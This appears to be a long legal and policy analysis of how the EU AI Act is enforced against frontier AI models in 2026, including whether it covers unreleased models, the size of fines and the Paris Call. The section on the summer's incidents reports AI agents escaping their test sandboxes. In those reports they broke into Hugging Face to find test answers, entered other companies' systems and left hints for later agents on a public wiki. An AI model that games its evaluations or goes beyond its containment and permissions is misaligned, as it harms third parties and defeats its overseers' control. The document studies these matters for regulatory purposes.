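Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission informs the AI Board and can then decide whether to use its powers.

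A case can also begin without the panel. Article 89 lets companies that build on a model complain about its provider, and a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the factual basis for an inquiry, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A provider's employees can report possible violations through a confidential whistleblower tool that the office launched for the start of enforcement.

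The AI Office may then invite the provider to a structured dialogue, which is a step in a legal procedure despite its name. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* explains that the office may open one before it requests information. It may do so again before it requests access to the model or orders a measure. Kestrel's developer might show within days that it had already found and blocked the attack, which would spare both sides a formal investigation. If it had not, it would know that the office could demand the same answers under threat of a fine.

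**Request for information.** Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. In Kestrel's case, officials might ask for the logs of its biological tests, including failed attempts, and the date the developer first learned of the weakness.

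**Evaluation.** Under Article 92, the Commission may test a model if it lacks the information to judge compliance or wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. For Kestrel, the experts could repeat the laboratory-planning test done before release, in which the filters cut the graduates' success rate from 37% to 21%. If the new method raised the rate to 36%, the safeguards would have largely failed.

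**Mitigation.** The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, for instance by limiting Kestrel's biological functions to vetted laboratories. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows this only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The developer may instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can close the case with a decision that makes them legally binding, unlike Anthropic's pledge to pause.

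If the risk remains, the Commission can have the provider restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. Article 93 calls all these measures "requests", but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists failure to comply with one as a ground for a fine.

The Commission can skip stages. It can send a request without an alert or a dialogue, and it can fine a provider for a breach without first ordering a measure. Article 93 allows restriction or withdrawal "where necessary and appropriate" and does not expressly require a prior evaluation.

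Mitigation is harder to order quickly. The Commission can order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative, without first evaluating the model. The clause that grants this power does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. On its wording, then, the Commission has to evaluate a model before it can order specific safeguards against, for example, a pathogen risk.

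Article 94 also gives the provider a right to be heard, borrowed from EU product law. The authority must normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, but it can act first if the matter is urgent. If Kestrel's developer had two weeks to answer questions, the experts took a month to run their tests and the developer then had ten working days to respond, an ordinary mitigation order would take about two months, whereas a company that wanted to cooperate could change its filters the same day.

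### What the maximum fine amounts to

The ceiling in Article 101, 3% of turnover or €15 million, affects small and large providers differently. If T is the annual worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × T

The two amounts are equal when T is €15 million ÷ 0.03, or €500 million. The fixed sum sets the limit below that turnover, and the percentage sets it above. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore in principle be fined up to 15% of it. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act* interprets turnover as that of the whole corporate group. On that reading, a large company could not lower its maximum fine by placing the model in a small subsidiary.

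News reports often give a much higher figure. For example, Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) described the duties of frontier developers and then wrote that fines under the Act reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover. Article 99, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, sets that ceiling for practices that Article 5 prohibits, such as harmful manipulation and unfair social scoring. A frontier developer could face it if its chatbot broke one of those bans, but the limit for inadequate testing or poor security of a model with systemic risk is 3%. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, confusing the two limits would raise the apparent maximum fine from €600 million to €1.4 billion.

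Three per cent of a company's annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. If a delay of several months would make a developer lose its lead over a rival, it might prefer to pay the fine. The power to take a model off the EU market is a stronger threat, since it affects all later income from European customers.

### The first requests

The Commission used its new powers within four weeks. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed on 1 September 2026 that it had sent requests for information to more than thirty companies, about model safety and security and about copyright. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so it may be the day they became public rather than the day they were sent. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, announced them on LinkedIn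 that weekend and wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply.

According to Mondaq, there were two sets of requests. The first went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered how they protected their models against physical, human and AI-related threats, used independent external evaluators, and monitored models after release. The second went to the companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal dialogues with the AI Office. It was for the missing summaries and details of how the companies complied with EU copyright law.

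According to Mondaq, the figure of more than thirty companies covers only the second set. The Commission did not publish the number of frontier developers that had to answer questions about safety, but it was probably much smaller. Press reports that present the whole action as a response to the summer's incidents with AI agents therefore exaggerate its focus on catastrophic risk.

The copyright requests show how dialogue and enforcement work together. The Commission sent formal questions to companies that had stayed away from the informal talks, and it can fine them if they ignore the questions or give misleading answers. Without this power, the companies would have faced no consequences for avoiding the talks.

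At the end of July, officials were still undecided about the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them before going public, and one official said the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally". In mid-September, *EU-Kommission* (2026), an article on the German trade site etailment, cited Heise in reporting that the Commission had sent formal questions to several companies about such incidents. Among other things, the Commission was concerned that OpenAI's models had used websites and communication channels that the company's own rules prohibited. In October, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, an agency report on cash.ch, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

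Virkkunen said in the same report that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The political message was clear, but only a measure under Article 93 could make it an obligation for a particular model. The September and October reports describe requests for information but no formal evaluation, order or fine, and no later step appears to have become public by December 2026. A request is a preliminary tool and does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

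### Staff and testing capacity

The AI Office has to check the work of companies that employ thousands of engineers. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but many worked on research funding, innovation and policy instead of supervision. Just before enforcement began, the EU added 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to the Financial Express article *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which cited the Associated Press.

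Pour Demain, a think tank, found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement required of it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone. The Omnibus gave the office more systems to supervise. It also states that the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but without affecting the EU's budgetary procedure, so the clause doesn't guarantee any particular number of posts.

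Outside experts make up for part of the shortage. The scientific panel has 60 independent members and had only recently first met when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford whose subjects include model testing, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. It had earlier invited bids for a contract to provide technical help with AI safety, and one part of the contract concerned the Commission's ability to evaluate the safety and security of AI agents.

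To test a frontier model, evaluators need not only a legal right of access but also enough skill to bring out what the model can do, enough computing power to run long tasks, and an environment that a capable agent cannot leave. They also have to keep their access secure. In May, journalists asked how the Commission would stop a powerful hacking model from reaching people who would misuse it if several Commission departments could use it. Regnier promised precautions but gave no details.

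The Commission responded to such doubts in September. A spokesman said that it would fully enforce the Act and that it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, etailment reported. The Commission was building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely on information from the companies, and it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this. It did not say which versions of their models it would test.

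The answer addresses the right weakness, because an order to mitigate a systemic risk depends on an evaluation. But in September the environments were still under construction, more than a year after the duties for frontier models had begun. Until the environments are ready, the AI Office will have to rely on contractors, panel members and tests that the companies run or pay for.

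## Summer 2026: rogue-agent incidents and the limits of the Act

The incidents that prompted the Commission's formal questions happened during the developers' own tests, and some of the models involved had never been on sale. Most duties under the AI Act depend on a provider placing a model on the EU market, so the Act may not cover these incidents.

### What happened

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test answers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI was testing versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, together with a more capable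 unreleased model.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The test environments should have been closed, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July.

Both companies briefed the Commission before they told the public, Reuters reported. On 31 July, officials had not ruled out a formal follow-up, and one came within weeks. According to Euronews, the companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent requests for information. Constantin (2026) repeats the Euronews account in *AI must remain under human direction* without having verified it.

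More cases became public in September. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had used DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Four security researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test.

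A week later OpenAI disclosed that an agent in training had reached the internet and sent at least 20 queries to another company's chatbot. An employee acknowledged the alarm within three minutes, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and nobody stopped it by hand for more than two hours, according to The Business Times' *Another OpenAI sandbox failure lets AI agent reach internet, prompting training pause* (2026).

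OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission about the wiki, though it may not have had to. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training firm's website, that nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and agents' chatter on a dormant wiki is far from serious harm to property.

In May, OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI did not report the incident. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission acknowledged that the Act had required a report. That position makes sense only if the Commission believed the Act applied to the models in that test.

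### The provisions that leave unreleased models out

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this definition does not cover a new model that is still in testing, so such a model cannot legally be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk either. A legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that the definition of a provider leads to the same result, because a company becomes the provider of a model by placing it on the market.

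Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before the developer markets them or puts them into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather reliable data. An escape fits this definition poorly because the developer was trying to keep the test inside the laboratory.

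Article 2(6) adds an exemption for systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo (2025) reads it narrowly in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. The EU's chemicals regulation makes a similar distinction, and Pistillo borrows its test, under which work is scientific if it takes place on a small scale under controlled conditions. By that test, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific, but using a frontier model to build its successor would not.

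Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act if they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company. The Act still covers a chatbot on general sale that an army also buys, but not a system built only for an intelligence service. Nothing in the public accounts of the summer's incidents suggests that this exclusion applied to them.

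Both sides can quote Recital 97. It exempts some models that a company uses only internally, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission concludes that these models cannot benefit from the exemption. The recital also repeats that the duties begin once a model is on the market and that the definition does not cover models in pre-market research.

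### The provisions that bring development in

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its marketing and use. Under Recital 110, these risks can arise at any point in the model's lifecycle, and Recital 114 calls for appropriate measures throughout.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main run in which the model acquires its general abilities. Any later development by the provider, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. This lets the Commission treat the provider's repeated modifications consistently, because an update does not count as a new model.

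The duty to notify the Commission supports the same conclusion, because it can arise before training begins. The legislators would have had little reason to require such early notice if they had wanted the Commission to ignore a model until its release.

"Placing on the market" can also cover some internal use. The European Commission interprets the term to include using a model for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. For example, if a company sells a chatbot in Germany and has an unreleased model screen every customer's request, that model is essential to the service, so the duties would apply to it. It would be harder to argue that they apply to an unreleased model that only writes research code for next year's product.

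Pistillo goes further, arguing that a general-purpose model normally has to be part of an AI system with tools and permissions to be useful inside the company. A company that makes this system available to its own staff in the EU puts it into service. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, so the duties for models would then apply. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would have the strange result that the Act covers a company's less capable internal systems but not its most capable ones.

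This argument has two weak points. It relies heavily on a recital, which under Court of Justice case law can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. It also may not cover all of the summer's incidents. Pistillo acknowledges that research and testing before internal deployment are arguably outside the Act, and several of the agents escaped during that kind of work.

### The Commission's claim and its critics

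Virkkunen defended the Act in October 2026 by saying that it covers the "whole life cycle" of a model. The Commission had already told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". On 9 October Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests for information covered, among other things, whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. Five days later, in Dublin, she presented the requests as proof that the AI Office had started to enforce the rules.

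Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that the Act generally excludes internal research models and pre-market testing, so it can fail to cover an incident in a controlled test. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also said that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. A company can credibly argue for a narrower reading than the enforcer's, because one of the law's main negotiators holds one.

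Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected the members' claim. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, he said the Commission could enforce the Act while a provider was still testing a model if the provider lost control of it and this affected the internal market. An official quoted by Euronews had made a similar point about models that break out of a test.

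This claim is narrower than Virkkunen's. If the duties apply from the start of pre-training, a developer must assess the danger of an escape and contain the model before anything goes wrong. If the Act becomes enforceable only when an escape affects the EU market, the Commission can act only after containment has failed. It could then hold the company responsible for earlier neglect only if the duty to contain the model already existed. Regnier's condition does not appear in the articles that set the Act's scope, but it resembles the definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the EU market. It also suits a law based on the EU's power to regulate the internal market.

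Huijts's reading fits the wording of the articles better. Articles 3(63) and 2(8) deal specifically with the time before release, and neither contains an exception for dangerous models or for models that escape. The word "development" in Article 55 still has a purpose on his reading, so it doesn't settle the matter. A provider that releases a model must have dealt with the risks from its development, such as theft of the weights during training.

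The Commission has the stronger argument about the Act's purpose. A model used only internally can still break into other companies' systems, so excluding such models would defeat much of the point of regulating systemic risk. The Court of Justice considers a law's purpose and context as well as its wording, so the Commission could win. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing.

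### Three cases

The answers depend on the model's position on the market, so the table covers each situation separately. The example is again Kestrel, the imaginary model whose developer releases it in the EU in November 2027.

| Situation | Do the duties on systemic risk apply? | How certain is the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel, already on the EU market, escapes during a test | Yes | Clear from the Act's wording |
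| The developer trains Kestrel further, and the unreleased version escapes | Yes, under the Commission's guidelines | Likely, but no court has confirmed it |
| Kestrel 2, a new model from a new pre-training run, escapes before anyone uses it | The Commission's position suggests yes; the wording of the articles suggests no | Open |
| Staff in the EU already use Kestrel 2 for their work when it escapes | The arguments for coverage are stronger | Open |
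| A model that its developer has never offered or used in the EU escapes | No | Clear in most circumstances |

Suppose Kestrel is already on the market when, in March 2028, it breaks out of a security test and enters the computers of a hospital in Lyon. Articles 3(63) and 2(8) do not exempt the developer, because both apply only before a model is on the market. The developer had to assess and reduce the risk of such an escape. The Commission can request documents, evaluate the model and, if the developer broke its duties, impose a fine.

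The developer might object that the tested version had no safeguards and was never available to customers, but under the guidelines, versions from the same pre-training run belong to the same model. The Hugging Face incident resembles this case if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers OpenAI's incident reportable but thinks future ones may not be. An incident involving only a new, unreleased model would raise harder questions.

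Even in this clear case, the Commission's strongest power, withdrawing Kestrel from the EU market, would not fully address the problem. Customers would lose access, but the developer could carry on testing the model in the same faulty environment. An order to improve the containment would be more useful, but the Act's wording would require the Commission to evaluate the model first.

Kestrel 2, an unreleased successor model, raises the most important open question because it is likely to be more capable than anything on the market. Its developer begins a new pre-training run in April 2028 and plans to release the model in December. In August an agent based on it escapes and disrupts a payment company in Milan.

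If the release goes ahead, the developer has to comply with the Act from then on, and it could hardly show that it had dealt with the model's risks while ignoring the escape. The Commission would therefore have some leverage over the developer, but only four months after the damage. If the developer abandons Kestrel 2 instead, then on Huijts's reading the model never comes under the Act. Abandonment is a realistic possibility, since OpenAI said after the chatbot incident in September 2026 that it would not resume training the model involved.

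The Code of Practice gives the Commission another argument. Signatories have promised to continue developing or using a model only if they consider its systemic risks acceptable, and to take measures throughout its lifecycle, including before release. Kestrel's developer has signed, so the AI Office could ask why the company continued the tests. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope. If the Act does not cover Kestrel 2, breaking a promise about it could only damage the developer's reputation and the AI Office's trust in the company.

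If staff in the developer's Paris office had been using Kestrel 2 as a coding assistant since June, the developer would find it harder to call the system a prototype, and Pistillo's argument about putting a system into service would apply. The argument would be weaker if all the users were in California, because the Act's definition refers to use in the Union.

The disagreement could reach court if the Commission took a formal decision, such as fining the developer for refusing to answer questions about Kestrel 2. The developer would have about two months to challenge the decision before the EU's General Court, arguing that the model was outside the Act, and the losing side could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Such cases usually take years, and Kestrel 2 would probably be obsolete by the end. As long as companies answer the Commission's questions voluntarily, no court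 has to rule on the question. That may suit both sides, because the Commission gets its information without risking a ruling against its powers, and the company avoids a public dispute.

Suppose an American company trains a model and sells access only to customers in the United States. An agent based on the model escapes and damages a Dutch logistics firm. Article 55 does not apply, even though the harm occurs in the EU, because the company has not placed the model on the EU market and is not its provider under the Act.

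Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign providers and deployers of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. This doesn't close the gap, because the provision covers systems rather than models and, according to Recital 22, is meant for output intended for use in the EU. An unplanned attack on a Dutch firm is not such output. The provision could apply if the company sent Heron's research results to a team in Dublin, one of the situations Pistillo considers, but that would still bring in the duties for systems before those for models.

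### Gaps that no interpretation closes

Even if the Court adopted the Commission's reading in full, the Act would not require approval before training or release. The Commission can therefore learn from a notification that a dangerous training run is under way without having had a chance to set conditions for it.

The Act also gives the Commission no express power to pause training. For a model already on the market, the Commission could argue that a pause in further training is a form of mitigation under Article 93. For an unmarketed model, it would first have to establish that the Act applied. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training with tool use on its most capable models until it had fixed the flaw. The company itself decided to pause and determined when the problem was solved.

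Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that providers can respond to a market restriction by saying they have fixed the problem or moved on to another model. He wanted regulators to say in advance which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has solved a safety problem. This would be a modest step because the Commission could do it in guidelines, at least for models the Act clearly covers. Such safeguards would have addressed the failure in several of the summer's incidents more directly than a ban on sales.

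California's Senate Bill 53 addresses internal models more explicitly than the Act does. Pistillo notes that it requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Like the Act, it does not require a licence for training.

Other EU laws fill only part of the gap. Huijts finds that the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to deal with systemic risks, applies only to a limited extent to an internal model that is not part of the regulated service. The EU's new Product Liability Directive compensates people, not companies such as Hugging Face. Gori also told Soares that manufacturers can argue that the product left their control against their will. EU rules on hacking require member states to punish intentional unauthorised access, but intent is difficult to prove against a developer whose agent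 broke out by accident.

The Commission also has limited reach over companies that stay away from the EU market. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a laboratory with a US address is within the regulator's reach. But if the laboratory keeps its most capable model out of the EU, the Commission cannot order that model withdrawn from the market.

A developer's decision to withhold a model from the EU does not necessarily keep it out of European products. Under the July 2025 guidelines, if the developer clearly excludes the EU market and another firm builds the model into a product for sale there, that firm counts as the model's provider. A small software company in Tallinn could then be responsible for testing a frontier model that it did not train and may not fully understand.

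Sometimes a foreign government decides who gets access to a model. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports that the United States had severely restricted distribution of Anthropic's Mythos abroad, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiations before it could test the model. An EU official admitted that this could happen again.

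## September to December 2026: talks, the Paris Call and demands for binding rules

The AI Act gives the Commission no express power to halt a training run. In the autumn of 2026, the first prominent call to slow down came from a developer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* reports that Amodei argued AI capabilities were advancing faster than the safeguards needed to control them. He wanted a more measured pace of development, stronger security standards and more cooperation between AI companies.

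Amodei's main example was the July break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their assignment in what he described as a highly coordinated way. He warned that within six to twelve months a more capable group of such agents could take over large parts of the internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and it describes something much harder than what the July agents did, which was to get into parts of one company's infrastructure. A persistent botnet on that scale would have to keep control of millions of machines while their owners tried to remove it.

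The call for cooperation follows from Anthropic's reasoning in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause on the grounds that a company that stops alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. A joint slowdown would remove that objection if all the relevant parties took part.

In late September OpenAI alone paused training with tool use, but it planned to resume once it had fixed the flaw that had let an agent reach the internet. Such a pause can prevent a repeat of the same accident, but it does little to slow frontier AI development as a whole, because rivals can continue.

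The heads of several frontier companies also promised to host "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that this could reveal more than the usual tests of a finished model through an external interface, because many of the dangers depend on how a developer uses and controls its models internally. The paper recommends that companies start the assessments immediately, beginning with how they monitor internal agents, what permissions those agents have and whether the models are aligned. It says evaluators should work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear route for raising an alarm. The promise is voluntary, so a company could narrow the evaluators' access if they found something awkward.

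### What von der Leyen offered

In her speech of 16 September, von der Leyen asked for a slowdown and offered talks to achieve it. She told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced AI companies had themselves said it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models", according to Help Net Security. She meant models that can help build more capable versions of themselves. She argued that governments had no reason to be vaguer about the danger than the companies. She also warned that models in development would allow hacking on a new scale and that adversaries would soon have them.

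Her second offer was a partnership in which the EU would work with Canada, the UK and others on evaluating and verifying advanced models, on early warning and on AI security. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) also reported her pledge of closer cooperation with like-minded countries. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney attended at her invitation, and she proposed widening the EU's trade agreement with Canada into an alliance that would cover AI.

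She announced no bill on frontier AI, but in the same speech she promised a Quality Jobs Act before the end of the year and an EU Kids Act that would bar children under 13 from social media. She also promised initiatives on the industrial use of AI in five sectors in November.

By 4 December, no date for the meeting with the laboratories and no result had been made public. Commission officials were in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic through the AI Office's compliance talks and the formal requests for information, but those contacts concerned duties under the AI Act, not a slowdown. The companies also have to be careful what they say to each other about a slowdown.

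### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". It also covers "concerted practices", so an informal understanding can breach it.

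If Kestrel's developer and its two largest rivals agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations before 2029, customers would wait longer for better models, and none of the three would have to fear that the others would overtake it. If they also persuaded cloud companies to refuse larger training runs to anyone else, they would shut out newcomers.

Such an agreement can fall within the prohibition even if its aim is worthy. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled on a plan by Irish beef processors to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter, with the companies that stayed paying those that left. The Court held that the plan had the object of restricting competition, even though the processors wanted to solve a crisis of overcapacity.

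The closest precedent on technical development is a case about diesel cars. In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed to avoid competing on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. An agreement between laboratories would also limit technical development, but it would hold back something they consider dangerous rather than something that would have benefited the public, and that difference matters for a possible exemption.

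The penalties for breaching Article 101 are also higher than those under the AI Act. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €2 billion for an unlawful agreement to slow down, compared with up to €600 million for failing to test a model properly.

The treaty allows an exemption under four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution or promote technical or economic progress; consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit; every restriction must be indispensable; and the companies must not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the market. Companies must judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and prove it if challenged.

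In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among manufacturers to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient washing machines. It estimated that the benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost of buying better machines. Laboratories would find this calculation much harder, because nobody can say with confidence how much a six-month delay would lower the chance of a catastrophe. They would also have to explain why a common standard for containing agents would not achieve the same result with less harm to competition. To work, a pause would have to include nearly all the leading developers, which makes the fourth condition difficult to meet.

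Huijts distinguishes cooperation on safety from coordination that limits output or protects established companies. He concludes that carefully structured discussions of common safety standards may be possible if they do not make it harder for companies to enter the market or expand.

The laboratories could agree on a containment test, publish the criteria, let newcomers take part and leave every company free to train larger models once it passed the test. They could also warn each other about a method of escape. They should not exchange release dates, prices or plans for future training runs, because this would help each laboratory predict its rivals' behaviour. An independent body could collect sensitive information and pass on only what the others needed for safety.

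The Commission could help because it enforces Article 101 as well as the AI Act. It can give companies informal guidance on a new legal question, or decide in the public interest that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. Encouragement from its President does not give companies the same protection. If a law required the slowdown and left companies no choice, complying would not breach Article 101, which applies only to conduct that companies choose themselves. American antitrust law would remain a separate problem for laboratories in California.

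### What the Paris Call contains

While the Commission's meeting still had no date, President Macron brought some of the same executives together on 9 November. About 50 people, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft, took part, many by video. The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The text makes three commitments. The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could encompass" testing protocols, benchmarks and stress-test results. If companies filled it, an outsider could compare two models on the same biological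 test, which the companies' separate reports rarely allow.

In the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories promise to comply strictly, throughout a model's lifecycle, with safety standards that the responsible national authorities have set or accepted. They also accept oversight by those authorities, as well as independent evaluation. Read broadly, the commitment covers models before release, the stage at which the AI Act's reach is in dispute. But it depends on national authorities setting or accepting standards, and adds little where they have not done so.

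ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports that developers are to inform the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the models. They are also to set up ways to interrupt a model's operation and strengthen internal supervision. Policymakers undertook to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

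The third commitment is to share information. The signatories want better early warning and reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control, and will study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of reprisals.

| Subject | Paris Call | AI Act and Code of Practice |
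|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers make independent evaluation easier | The Code normally requires it; the Commission can demand access to models the Act covers |
| Publishing results | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format | Signatories of the Code publish summaries where necessary for assessing or reducing risk |
| Incidents | Stronger alerts; study of an international mechanism | Reports to the AI Office; the Code's first deadlines run from 2 to 15 days |
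| Stopping a model | Developers set up shutdown mechanisms | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market |
| Limits on risk | No shared limits | Each signatory of the Code defines its own risk tiers |
| Breach | No sanctions in the announcement | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Call goes beyond EU law mainly on publication and international alerts. Companies that had signed the Code had already made more precise commitments on testing and incidents. As Stanciuc notes, the Call also lacks shared risk limits. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness, which means that a company with a reliable shutdown mechanism still decides when to use it.

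### Who signed and who stayed away

Six governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Only Finland, France and the Netherlands are EU members. The ten companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil-society and research organisations also signed, including Bengio's LawZero, and the text remained open to other signatories.

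Google, Meta and China did not sign, and xAI is not on the list. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, took part, but the United States did not sign. The leaders of Japan, the UK and Sierra Leone also attended but do not appear among the signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* names Japan as an early supporter, but the official list does not confirm this. Libnanews reports that Japan's Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

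Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, reported that the list of participants included no official EU representatives, and contrasted this with the bloc's role in setting common rules. The absence mattered in practice because the AI Office supervises most of the leading Western developers and already receives incident reports. A new alert system that bypassed it could make companies report the same event twice in different formats.

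Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the statement, but that without regulators to follow up, "it will never work". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The French announcement gave no timetable, so a company that has published nothing after a year can still say that it is working on its commitments.

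### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

On 13 November, four days after the Paris Call, the heads of state or government of all 27 member states discussed AI at their informal meeting in Dublin. Their two guests, Geoffrey Hinton and Arthur Mensch, came from different sides of the debate. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Mensch runs Mistral, which asked the EU in 2025 to postpone the AI Act by two years and later signed both the Code of Practice and the Paris Call.

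The meeting produced no legal obligation for AI companies. The leaders agreed to return to the subject on 5 February 2027, twelve weeks later. The Brussels Times reported this alongside a €500 billion plan for technological sovereignty. Many governments see dependence on foreign AI as a separate danger. That concern can lead them to support stricter supervision of American laboratories, but it can also make them reluctant to burden Mistral.

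### Proposals for a treaty on the nuclear model

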